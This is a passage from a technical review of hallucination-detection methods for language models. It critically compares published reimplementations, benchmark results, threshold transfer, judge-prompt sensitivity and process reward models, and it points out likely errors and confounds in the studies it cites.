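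This makes the implementation a more likely cause. Li and colleagues used a different language model to decide which answers mean the same, because the one they would have preferred did not run on their system. They also weight each sample by its likelihood. If $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood of sample $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Exponentiating the log-likelihoods can give one sample nearly all the weight. Suppose five samples have five different meanings, one with a log-likelihood of −2 and the others with −7. With equal weights, the entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, the highest possible value. With the likelihood weights, the first sample gets 97% and the entropy falls to 0.16, which looks like near agreement. A gap of five is easy to reach if the log-likelihood is summed over all tokens, because longer answers have lower totals.

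Li and colleagues do not make clear whether their stored values are sums or averages per token. Their formula for length-normalised entropy uses the same values without dividing by length, so if they are sums, that detector is not length-normalised. If they are averages, the weights are less extreme than in the example. The choice could matter a lot, because length-normalised semantic entropy did far better than the ordinary version in tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues.

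Long answers create a further problem for semantic entropy, which groups samples that entail each other. Llama 3.1 8B writes out its reasoning on arithmetic word problems, and two long solutions rarely entail each other even when they reach the same number. If every sample forms its own group, weighting the samples equally gives all questions nearly the same entropy, and weighting them by likelihood only adds differences in likelihood. This may be why semantic entropy scored 0.515 and 0.503 on the two arithmetic sets, while lexical similarity scored 0.723 and 0.770 on the same samples.

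None of this explains why perplexity did so much better in OpenHalDet, but a difference in prompts might. Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, while the question-answering instructions that Li and colleagues list contain no such request.

By contrast, the two teams' results for EigenScore agree, even though Li and colleagues changed several details of the method. They used five samples instead of ten, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens instead of taking the last token, and read the last stored layer instead of a middle one. On TriviaQA, their score for Llama 3.1 8B is within 0.005 of the zero-shot score in *The Illusion of Progress*. How the activations are combined is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for EigenScore's weak results on this model. It did worse than perplexity on all eight question-answering sets in OpenHalDet and in all six comparisons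 by Janiak and colleagues.

A method can beat a baseline on a new model simply because the baseline does badly there. On Mistral 7B, EigenScore beat perplexity in all six comparisons, even though it did slightly worse there than on Llama. Without examples in the prompt, EigenScore averaged 0.656 on Mistral and 0.686 on Llama, while perplexity fell from 0.725 on Llama to 0.570 on Mistral.

### Different methods under one name

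MIND scores 0.75 to 0.78 on question answering in OpenHalDet, but in PARALLAX it scores 0.48 to 0.53 on five of the six datasets and 0.67 on HaluBench. The tested models differ in the main results, but both teams also tested Llama 3.3 70B on questions from TruthfulQA and HaluEval:

| Detector | TruthfulQA, OpenHalDet | TruthfulQA, PARALLAX | HaluEval, OpenHalDet | HaluEval, PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
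| MIND | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy probes | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI variant) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| HaloScope | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

On TruthfulQA, the gaps are 0.30 for MIND and 0.26 for the semantic entropy probes, the two detectors that the teams trained on different labels. The gaps for the other detectors are no more than 0.07.

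MIND is meant to learn without human labels. Li and colleagues thought its original method of creating training labels was too closely tied to its own setting, so they trained the network on correctness labels from GPT-4o-mini instead. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained theirs on labels derived from entropy. SAPLMA was trained on correctness labels in both studies, and its score on TruthfulQA fell by only 0.06 when the answers came from the dataset instead of the model. The difference in labels is therefore the best explanation for MIND's gap on TruthfulQA. MIND's high scores in OpenHalDet show that a network trained on these internal states can learn from correctness labels, but they do not support the claim that MIND works without them.

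The same change affects semantic entropy probes even more. Kossen and colleagues designed them to predict semantic entropy and compared them with accuracy probes, which learn from correctness labels. According to its description, OpenHalDet's version also learns from correctness labels, so it is closer to an accuracy probe than to the original method. Kossen and colleagues claimed an advantage on unfamiliar questions, but OpenHalDet trains and tests on the same dataset, so its results neither confirm nor contradict that claim.

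OpenHalDet is inconsistent about how two of the methods were trained. An overview table lists MIND as unsupervised and the semantic entropy probe as trained on semantic entropy, but in the detailed descriptions both are trained on correctness labels. The cost analysis includes a version named "SEP-SE" that needs five extra answers per question, as training on semantic entropy would. Li and colleagues may have built both versions of the probe, but the detailed description fits only the one trained on correctness labels.

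On HaluEval, all six detectors score much lower in PARALLAX than in OpenHalDet, including those whose training did not change. The origin of the answers is a better explanation for this drop than training. The detectors judged answers written by Llama 3.3 in OpenHalDet, but correct and false answers supplied by the dataset in PARALLAX. EigenScore, which does not use the supplied answer, falls from 0.79 to 0.50.

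By the same reasoning, EigenScore should score about 0.50 on PARALLAX's version of TruthfulQA, which has equal numbers of right and wrong answers to the same questions. It scores 0.59 instead, which is hard to explain, and the match with OpenHalDet's 0.59 is probably a coincidence.

The sampling temperature raises another doubt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe ten "stochastic" samples per question, but their reproducibility appendix gives a temperature of 0 for every generation run. At that setting a model normally repeats the same answer, so EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT would have no disagreement to measure. Consistent with this, EigenScore scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets. But the activation-variance detector, which also depends on differences between samples, scored 0.82 on HaluBench, so at least some samples must have varied.

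It can even be unclear which method a team rebuilt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu and Li and colleagues cite different papers as the source of PRISM. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe it in one place as combining signals through cross-attention and in another as reading internal states after a prompt about truth. On RAGTruth, their version scored 0.39, while Li and colleagues' version scored 0.60 to 0.80.

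Some scores in OpenHalDet appear to result from mistakes in running or reporting the experiments. HaloScope's AUROC, reported as a percentage to two decimal places, is identical on both Llama models for 9 of the 17 datasets. The two models gave different answers and made different errors, so nine exact matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. Li and colleagues may have reused one model's stored results for the other. HaloScope's scores on at least one of the two models are unreliable.

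A similar pattern appears on Qwen3 8B, where length-normalised entropy and perplexity have identical scores on 13 datasets. This may be because the code uses the average token probability of the main answer when the likelihoods for the five samples are missing, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. If so, comparing the two detectors on those datasets compares perplexity with itself. This explanation may be incomplete, because SAR, another detector in the benchmark, needs the same likelihoods and has different scores.

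### Rebuilt methods as baselines for a new one

Bera and colleagues, by contrast, rebuilt older detectors to show that their own, BEACON, does better. BEACON combines 31 measurements, including semantic entropy, in a classifier trained on labelled answers. On a test set that mixes seven datasets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for SelfCheckGPT. The older detectors gave raw scores with no training, so part of the gain comes from the labels.

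Another part probably comes from mixing the datasets. The share of answers labelled as hallucinated ranges from 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. With the dataset sizes that Bera and colleagues list, a rule that scores each answer only by its dataset's hallucination rate would have an AUROC of 0.78. (The 0.78 is approximate because the listed sizes add up to 6,017, while the paper gives a total of 7,617.) When they trained and tested the classifier on each dataset separately, it scored between 0.54 and 0.75, averaging 0.63.

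Bera and colleagues rescaled the measurements within each dataset, which makes the source of a question harder to recognise. The classifier may still detect the source, for example because answers to yes-or-no questions vary less. A larger training set could also explain some of the difference between the separate and mixed scores.

One baseline in the study, cluster entropy, has its direction reversed. It measures how evenly the sampled answers spread over groups, and its AUROC is 0.28. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, far above the 0.60 of the best baseline in the comparison. Cluster entropy is also the most important of the classifier's 31 measurements. Higher disagreement should mean higher risk, so the reversed direction points to a mistake in the code or to differences between the mixed datasets. OpenHalDet's scoring rule would have counted the same measurement as 0.72, so the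 two studies could publish very different numbers for the same scores.

### What a failed rebuild can refute

When a rebuilt method scores low, either the new code implements it incorrectly, the settings don't suit the new data, the labels are unsound, or the original claim doesn't extend to the new models. More than one of these may be true, and the score alone does not show which. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may not match the original configurations.

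A team can separate these possibilities by first running its code in the original setting. If EigenScore reaches about 0.80 on CoQA with LLaMA 7B, as its developers reported, the code probably works. The team can then change the model, the questions and the labels one at a time to see where the advantage disappears. If the score is low in the original setting, the likely causes are the team's code, a missing detail in the published description or an error in the original result. OpenHalDet describes the original settings in Appendix B, but Li and colleagues did not rerun the experiments in them.

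Agreement between independent rebuilds can partly make up for this. Two teams are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, so when both find that EigenScore trails perplexity on Llama 3.1 8B, the cause is more likely to be the method than either team's code. The evidence against semantic entropy is weaker, because one team found it consistently behind and another found it ahead on the same model and question set. The rebuilds of MIND and semantic entropy probes changed what the detectors learn from, so they do not settle whether the original gains were real.

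SAPLMA has the strongest record of the seven methods. It beat perplexity on all four main models in OpenHalDet and scored high on two of the six datasets in PARALLAX. But neither team kept its original design. Azaria and Mitchell used a network with three hidden layers and tested it on topics absent from its training data. Li and colleagues used two hidden layers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a logistic regression, and both teams' main results come from training and testing on the same dataset. The rebuilds support the broader but more modest claim that a classifier trained on internal states can detect errors when its training data includes labelled answers of the same kind as those it is tested on.

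## New models, new data and different prompts

The rebuilt detectors were tested with several conditions changed at once. Other studies change only one or two, such as the tested model or the prompt.

A lower score on new models, data or prompts refutes a detector's claimed advantage only if the detector no longer beats its baseline. Suppose a new detector scores 0.80 and its baseline 0.70. If they score 0.68 and 0.60 on harder questions, both are less useful, but the new detector is still better. If they score 0.75 and 0.78 instead, the new detector's score has fallen less than in the first case, but it no longer beats the baseline.

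### New tested models

Changing the tested model can reverse a ranking. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, compared two ways of using semantic entropy on TriviaQA. One samples five answers to the same question. The other rewords the question five times and takes one answer to each version, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The AUROC scores were:

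| Tested model | Sampled answers | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.636 | 0.761 |

Sampling scores 0.026 higher than rewording on Llama and 0.125 lower on Gemma. Taparia and colleagues suggest that larger models' errors depend more on how a question is phrased. Within the Gemma family, sampling did better at 1 billion parameters and rewording did better at 12 and 27 billion, but neither method's score changed steadily with size. The answers were marked with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3, so differences in answer length between the models could explain part of the reversal.

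The study with the most models is less informative about this than its size suggests. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, covered 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, four datasets and five decoding methods. Their detectors included word overlap, a classifier named Critic that learned to recognise unfaithful replies in dialogues, and an LLM judge. (They call the judge GPT-4, but the appendix gives the model as gpt-4o-mini.)

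The 37 models produced answers for only two of the datasets, and the team had no human labels for those answers. To measure the detectors' agreement with people, it used the responses that came with the other two datasets, BEGIN and HaluEval. BEGIN's responses come from much older models, such as GPT-2 and T5. The study can therefore show how detectors perform when the data change, but not whether a detector's accuracy differs among the 37 models.

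The scores below are weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful responses, weighted by the number of each. The last column shows the score that flagging every response as hallucinated would get, given the share of hallucinated responses.

| Test data | Critic | LLM judge | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| BEGIN, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
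| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Critic beats the judge on two of the three BEGIN sets but falls far behind it on HaluEval. Part of its success on BEGIN came from flagging 96% of the CMU-DoG responses and 97% of the TopicalChat ones, which gave it about the same scores as a rule that flags every response. Of the three BEGIN results, only the one on Wizard of Wikipedia clearly shows that Critic can tell which responses to flag.

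Kulkarni and colleagues also examined how each detector's average score changes with the size of the tested model. They expected larger models to hallucinate less, so they considered a detector suspect if its scores did not show this trend. They reported that only the judge's scores depended on model size on both datasets, but their table of significance tests lists p-values below 0.05 on both datasets for four other measures, including ROUGE-L. A flat trend is also ambiguous, because the larger models may not have hallucinated less on those questions. Refusals further complicate the comparison. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their word similarity to the source but improved their scores from Critic and the judge.

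Most experiments on detectors use open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024. The leading commercial systems of late 2026 are far more capable, but tests on them have been narrow because limited access rules out many detectors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) included GPT-5 in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* but could measure only its stated confidence and the agreement among its answers. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in *JudgeSense*, but as judges of text from other sources. Neither study shows whether semantic entropy or a probe would keep its advantage on a current leading model.

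### Detectors for image descriptions

Newer models have already changed the ranking of detectors for vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six such models to describe 5,000 photographs. The detectors had to find objects mentioned in a caption but absent from the photograph.

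Three of the detectors use the model's internal signals. GLSim and Contextual Lens compare the model's representation of a word with its representations of the image, and SVAR measures how much the model attends to the image when it writes the word. The simplest baseline is the log-likelihood of the word. The last column gives results for scoring each object only by how far into the caption it appears, as a fraction of the caption's length.

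| Tested model | Log-likelihood | GLSim | Contextual Lens | SVAR | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.793 | 0.742 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.654 | 0.802 | 0.539 | 0.762 | 0.727 |

On LLaVA, the oldest of the three models, all the internal detectors beat log-likelihood, a very simple baseline, by at least 0.09. But GLSim falls behind log-likelihood on Qwen3-VL, and Contextual Lens falls behind it on Gemma 4. SVAR stays ahead of log-likelihood on all six models.

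An object's position in the text helps predict whether it is hallucinated, because models tend to name real objects first and invent objects later. To test whether the detectors use this shortcut, the team removed the sentences before an object and measured how much its risk score fell. It then replaced those sentences with uninformative text of the same kind, which removes their content but hardly changes the object's position. By this comparison, position accounts for about 20% of the fall in score for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim and 93% for SVAR.

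SVAR does not beat position on the two LLaVA models and ties with it on InstructBLIP, another older model. On the three newer models it leads position by 0.03 to 0.05, which suggests that it contains some information beyond position. Its reliance on position is still a weakness, because detectors that depend on position fell to near chance when a different prompt made hallucinations appear earlier in the text.

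### Training on one set of questions and testing on another

Doubts about whether probes work on new data date back to at least 2024, when B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann published "Still no lie detector for language models" (*Philosophical Studies*), which examined SAPLMA and CCS. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found both methods perform poorly under basic shifts in the data. Later transfer tests, such as those of ReDeEP, also found large drops in performance in some settings.

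Bhandari and colleagues' own experiment goes further by showing a change of rank. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, sampling 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions for training. An ordinary binary probe uses the activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is right.

Their alternative adds the word "True" or "False" after the answer, and the probe predicts whether that word correctly labels the answer. "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong one count as agreement, and the other two combinations count as disagreement. All four combinations are equally common in training, so a long answer, for example, is as likely to be in one group as the other, and length alone does not predict the label.

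Both kinds of probe were small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. The tested models wrote their own answers to HaluEval's questions, so the dataset's false answers from ChatGPT were not used. PopQA covers less famous people and things. The table gives the AUROC scores.

| Tested model | Test questions | Binary probe | Four-class probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
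| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

On Gemma and Llama, the binary probe scored higher than the four-class probe on new TriviaQA questions but lower on both other datasets. A paper that tested these models only on TriviaQA would have recommended the probe that transfers worse. On Qwen, the order reversed only on PopQA, by 0.012. Changing the dataset does not always lower the score, since the four-class probe on Llama scored slightly higher on HaluEval than on TriviaQA.

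Bhandari and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the removal of shortcuts such as answer length, but their design does not remove them completely. If wrong answers tend to be long, a probe can learn that "True" is appropriate after short answers and "False" after long ones, and so predict agreement without using any information about the facts. A neural network can learn such a combination, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that this remains to be checked. The two probes also read activations at different words, which could affect transfer.

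Which classifier works best depends just as much on the data. On Qwen, the simplest linear probe, which takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups, scored worst of the four classifiers on TriviaQA validation questions (0.541) and best on PopQA (0.672). The PopQA labels are also a problem because models often asked which person or thing a question meant, and the string matching used to mark answers counted these requests as wrong.

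### Different kinds of error

A ranking can change with the data even if no detector uses a shortcut, because detectors respond to different kinds of error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chooses Clapton, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

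Tong and colleagues' detector finds the keyword with the most influence on the model's choice, removes it and checks whether the model switches to the other answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.910 on ScientistQA questions whose facts the model had learned. ScientistQA is meant to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. The researchers do not expect the same advantage everywhere, arguing that uncertainty methods suit answers that vary from run to run and that checks against outside evidence suit cases where the model has learned a falsehood. A detector that leads on one mixture of errors may therefore lose that lead on another.

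Confident errors based on misleading associations are a problem for many detectors. Wang and colleagues studied these errors using 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on texts describing half of these people.

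If $\rho$ is zero, a model has no basis for guessing about a person it has never read about, and this can show in its uncertainty. At $\rho = 0.9$, the model can guess confidently from the surname. As $\rho$ increased, AUROC dropped sharply for the methods tested, which included perplexity, entropy measures, an attention score and a linear probe. Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified kind of learning, that any model that generalises well will pick up such correlations.

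The real questions came from SimpleQA, and the strength of an association was estimated by how often the things named in the question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, every detector did worse as the association became stronger. On the 20% of questions with the strongest associations, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

This fall in absolute score does not refute a claim that one detector beats another, although such a lead has little value when all the detectors perform close to chance. On GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, stated confidence and agreement among ten answers both rose with the strength of the association. That makes errors harder to find only if accuracy does not rise as well.

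Real conversations differ too, because not all the errors in them are factual. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 800 responses from people's chatbot conversations in 2023. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the responses, and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers.

Of the 251 hallucinated responses, 85 conflicted with the user's request instead of the facts. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamine and the model describes what amphetamine is. A detector of false statements could reasonably pass that response, but this would count as an error. Ren and colleagues concluded that language models prompted to find the hallucinations were not yet good enough. The labels limit how high a detector can score, since the average F1 between pairs of human annotators was only 0.738.

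### Thresholds, typing errors and chat history

Anyone who uses a detector also has to choose a threshold for rejecting answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well thresholds carry over for 19 methods. They chose thresholds on 500 labelled answers so that a detector would catch a given share $r_i^*$ of the wrong ones, then measured the share $r_i$ that it caught on other questions. Averaging the difference over all target shares gives

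$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_i |r_i^* - r_i|,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of targets. If a threshold meant to catch 80% of wrong answers catches 65%, the error for that target is 0.15. A detector whose thresholds always flag everything, or nothing, has an average error of 0.5.

The table shows the errors on Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, with thresholds chosen on three different sets. The third, GSM8K, contains school arithmetic problems.

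| Detector | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Perplexity | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

The five detectors have nearly equal error when their thresholds are set on TriviaQA itself, but when the thresholds are set on arithmetic problems, EigenScore's error is four times that of semantic entropy. The detector with the highest AUROC may therefore be a poor choice for someone who has no labelled answers from the intended use, although this does not contradict any published AUROC. Only four of the 19 methods kept their error below 0.10 in every test: semantic entropy, MARS (a weighted average of token probabilities), and two measures of how scattered the sampled answers are.

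Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts by putting three earlier questions and answers before each question or by inserting one or two typos. Most methods did about as well as before. The main exception was an attention-based detector when the prompt contained earlier conversation.

An instruction to avoid hesitation and answer with conviction hurt the detectors more. For GPT-4o-mini, the team used an automated search to find a similar instruction. Detectors based on token probabilities lost the most on GPT-4o-mini, while those that compare sampled answers were more resistant. Because the losses were unequal, such a prompt can change the detectors' ranking as well as lower their scores. This kind of prompt is plausible in practice, since many commercial products put instructions about tone before the user's question.

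### Different decoding

Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, affects both the answer and the probabilities that many detectors use. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine decoding methods using two simple detectors: the probability of the whole answer and the average entropy of the model's predictions for each token.

They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which shows how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when a user first rejects those the detector rates riskiest. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a negative score means that the detector tends to rate better answers as riskier. The results for TriviaQA include contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which the tested model assigns a higher probability than a weaker model does.

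| Tested model | Decoding | Answer probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Greedy | 63.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Contrastive | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Greedy | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrastive | 17.8 | 22.3 |

On Llama 2, answer probability leads by 14 points with greedy decoding but trails by 9 with contrastive decoding. On Llama 3, its half-point lead with greedy decoding is too small to be meaningful, and it again trails with contrastive decoding. The measure of answer quality was ROUGE-L, which, like answer probability, is biased against long answers. This shared bias may explain part of the 14-point lead on Llama 2.

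Hashimoto and colleagues mainly conclude that another method, contrastive search, which discourages repetition, gives the best uncertainty estimates on average. Its advantage over greedy decoding is at most one point when answer probability is the detector. For Llama 2, the reported averages do not match the seven scores they summarise, and recalculating them puts greedy decoding ahead by 0.1.

### Rewording the instructions to a judge

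An LLM judge can also serve as a detector by answering whether a statement is true, which makes the wording of the question part of the detector. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked 25 judges about 250 statements from TruthfulQA, using two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also repeated the same instruction for comparison.

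On average, agreement was 0.057 lower between two wordings of a prompt than between two runs of the same wording, so rewording changed about six more verdicts in every hundred than rerunning did. The drop was 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.016 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.140 for Magistral Small. The team had withdrawn and replaced an earlier version of the benchmark that exaggerated the effect, partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of yes and no.

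These figures measure stability, not accuracy, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdicts under both wordings gets a perfect score. But they do limit how much accuracy can change. Opus gave the same verdict under both wordings for 96% of the statements, so its accuracy can differ between them by at most four points. For Magistral Small, the limit is almost 20 points. One judge's two-point lead over another could therefore depend on the wording, but Bellibatlu and colleagues did not test whether the ranking of judges changes.

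In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect. They gave five judges five wordings of each instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of marks. Repeating one prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, kappa averaged 0.69 when judges rated whether a source supported an answer and 0.47 when they rated whether the answer was correct. For correctness, kappa ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-OSS 120B.

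The rating scale explains part of the difference between the two studies. Subasic and colleagues asked for correctness ratings from 1 to 5, which leave more room for disagreement than yes or no. In JudgeSense, too, the loss was about three times as large for 1-to-5 ratings of a summary's coherence. But Subasic and colleagues found even lower agreement on yes-or-no questions such as whether a reply was interesting, so vague criteria also seem to make wording matter more.

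Subasic and colleagues also tested whether wording changes which model appears best. They used one judge to rank four models by the correctness of their answers to SQuAD questions. The models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and two models exchanged first place. On one set of dialogues, the order never changed. These rankings cover the tested models, not detectors, but they matter indirectly for detectors because a judge whose verdicts depend on wording may also supply the labels.

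### Mistakes in reasoning

Some detectors look for faulty steps in a solution instead of false facts. *ProcessBench* (2024) is the standard test for mathematics. A detector must identify the first wrong step in a solution or declare the whole solution correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A detector that finds the first error in 60% of the flawed solutions and accepts 90% of the correct ones scores 72.

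The benchmark compares two kinds of detector. A process reward model is trained to score each step, usually on solutions with labelled steps. A critic model is a general language model prompted to find the first mistake. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores for both on the benchmark's four sources of problems, which become harder from left to right:

| Detector | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
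|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | Reward model | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Critic | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

Every detector does worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but o1-mini leads throughout, including on the harder problems. Llama 3.3 drops in rank, from level with the Qwen reward model on GSM8K to 23 points behind it on Omni-MATH. Neither critics nor reward models are consistently better in the table. The strongest critic beats both reward models, but the Qwen reward model beats GPT-4o on all four sources.

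Comparisons between a trained reward model and a critic are hard to interpret when their underlying models differ. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same base model and prompt template for both. It reports that training helps most on more complex reasoning, where the model's separate judgements are less reliable.

The amount of labelled data also matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a reward model that beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on MATH. The older Qwen model still has the best overall result in that comparison, helped by many more step labels.

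Scores fall again outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tested 22 reward models and language models on scientific and logical reasoning and found them markedly worse at detecting errors there than in mathematics. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a reward model trained with step labels scored 49.5 on reasoning from many subjects, while a version trained only on whether each solution contained an error scored 46.0. Step labels still helped after the change of subject in that experiment, but only slightly.

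A good score for judging final answers does not replace these tests. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that recognising a correct final answer and finding a faulty step are different abilities. For example, a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number.

ProcessBench dates from December 2024, so its solutions come from models of that time. A high score for a 2026 detector shows that it can find the mistakes of older models. Current reasoning models write longer solutions and make fewer simple errors, so a detector that beats others on the old solutions may not beat them on new ones. Testing this would require a set of solutions from current models, with the first wrong step labelled in each.

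## Weak baselines, unequal tuning and chance

Even with correctly labeled answers and clean test data, a detector can outscore other detectors without being based on a better idea. Its developers may have run the others badly, left out the strongest ones, tuned only their own method, or been lucky.

### A likelihood score from a single answer

Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and EigenScore need several sampled answers to each question, which makes them expensive. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, proposed G-NLL, a much cheaper score that uses one answer. The tested model answers by greedy decoding, and the score is the negative log-likelihood of the whole answer:

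$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \max_{v}\, p(v \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.80, twice its perplexity score, because G-NLL does not average over tokens. G-NLL needs token probabilities but no labels, extra samples or settings.

The theoretical argument for G-NLL is based on scoring rules, which measure how well a probability forecast matches what happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the uncertainty in a model's output is the entropy over all possible answers, which sampling methods are designed to estimate. Under the zero-one rule, which depends only on whether the most likely outcome occurred, the uncertainty is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. G-NLL approximates this quantity on a logarithmic scale.

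Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy over a very large set of possible answers, whereas greedy decoding usually finds an answer close to the most likely one. Aichberger and colleagues confirmed this on artificial distributions with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens, which are small enough to calculate the entropy and find the most likely answer exactly. But being easier to estimate does not necessarily make a quantity a better sign of error, so the case for G-NLL also needs experiments on real answers.

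They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, each with and without instruction tuning, on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and the arithmetic set SVAMP. The rivals were five entropy measures computed from ten samples. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the five. It came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and marking method, and the lead was statistically significant in five of them. These are the averages over the six models:

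| Answers | Marking | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Word overlap | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Short phrases | LLM judge | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Full sentences | LLM judge | 0.606 | 0.617 |

G-NLL's lead on short phrases falls from 0.019 to about 0.011 when an LLM judge scores the answers instead of word overlap. G-NLL and word overlap are both biased against long answers, which probably explains part of the larger lead under word overlap. On the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, G-NLL trailed the best sampling method in all three settings, by up to 0.038.

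The choice of baselines also matters. The standard version of semantic entropy averaged 0.690, so a comparison with that version alone would have given G-NLL a lead of 0.031, more than twice the reported one. Aichberger and colleagues rightly included the stronger versions, but they left out other baselines that also build on sampling. The same three researchers later worked with Ielanskyi on the comparison of 14 methods under averaged LLM judges. In that comparison, G-NLL reached the top three less often than length-normalised semantic entropy and SentenceSAR, which weights sampled answers by their similarity to one another.

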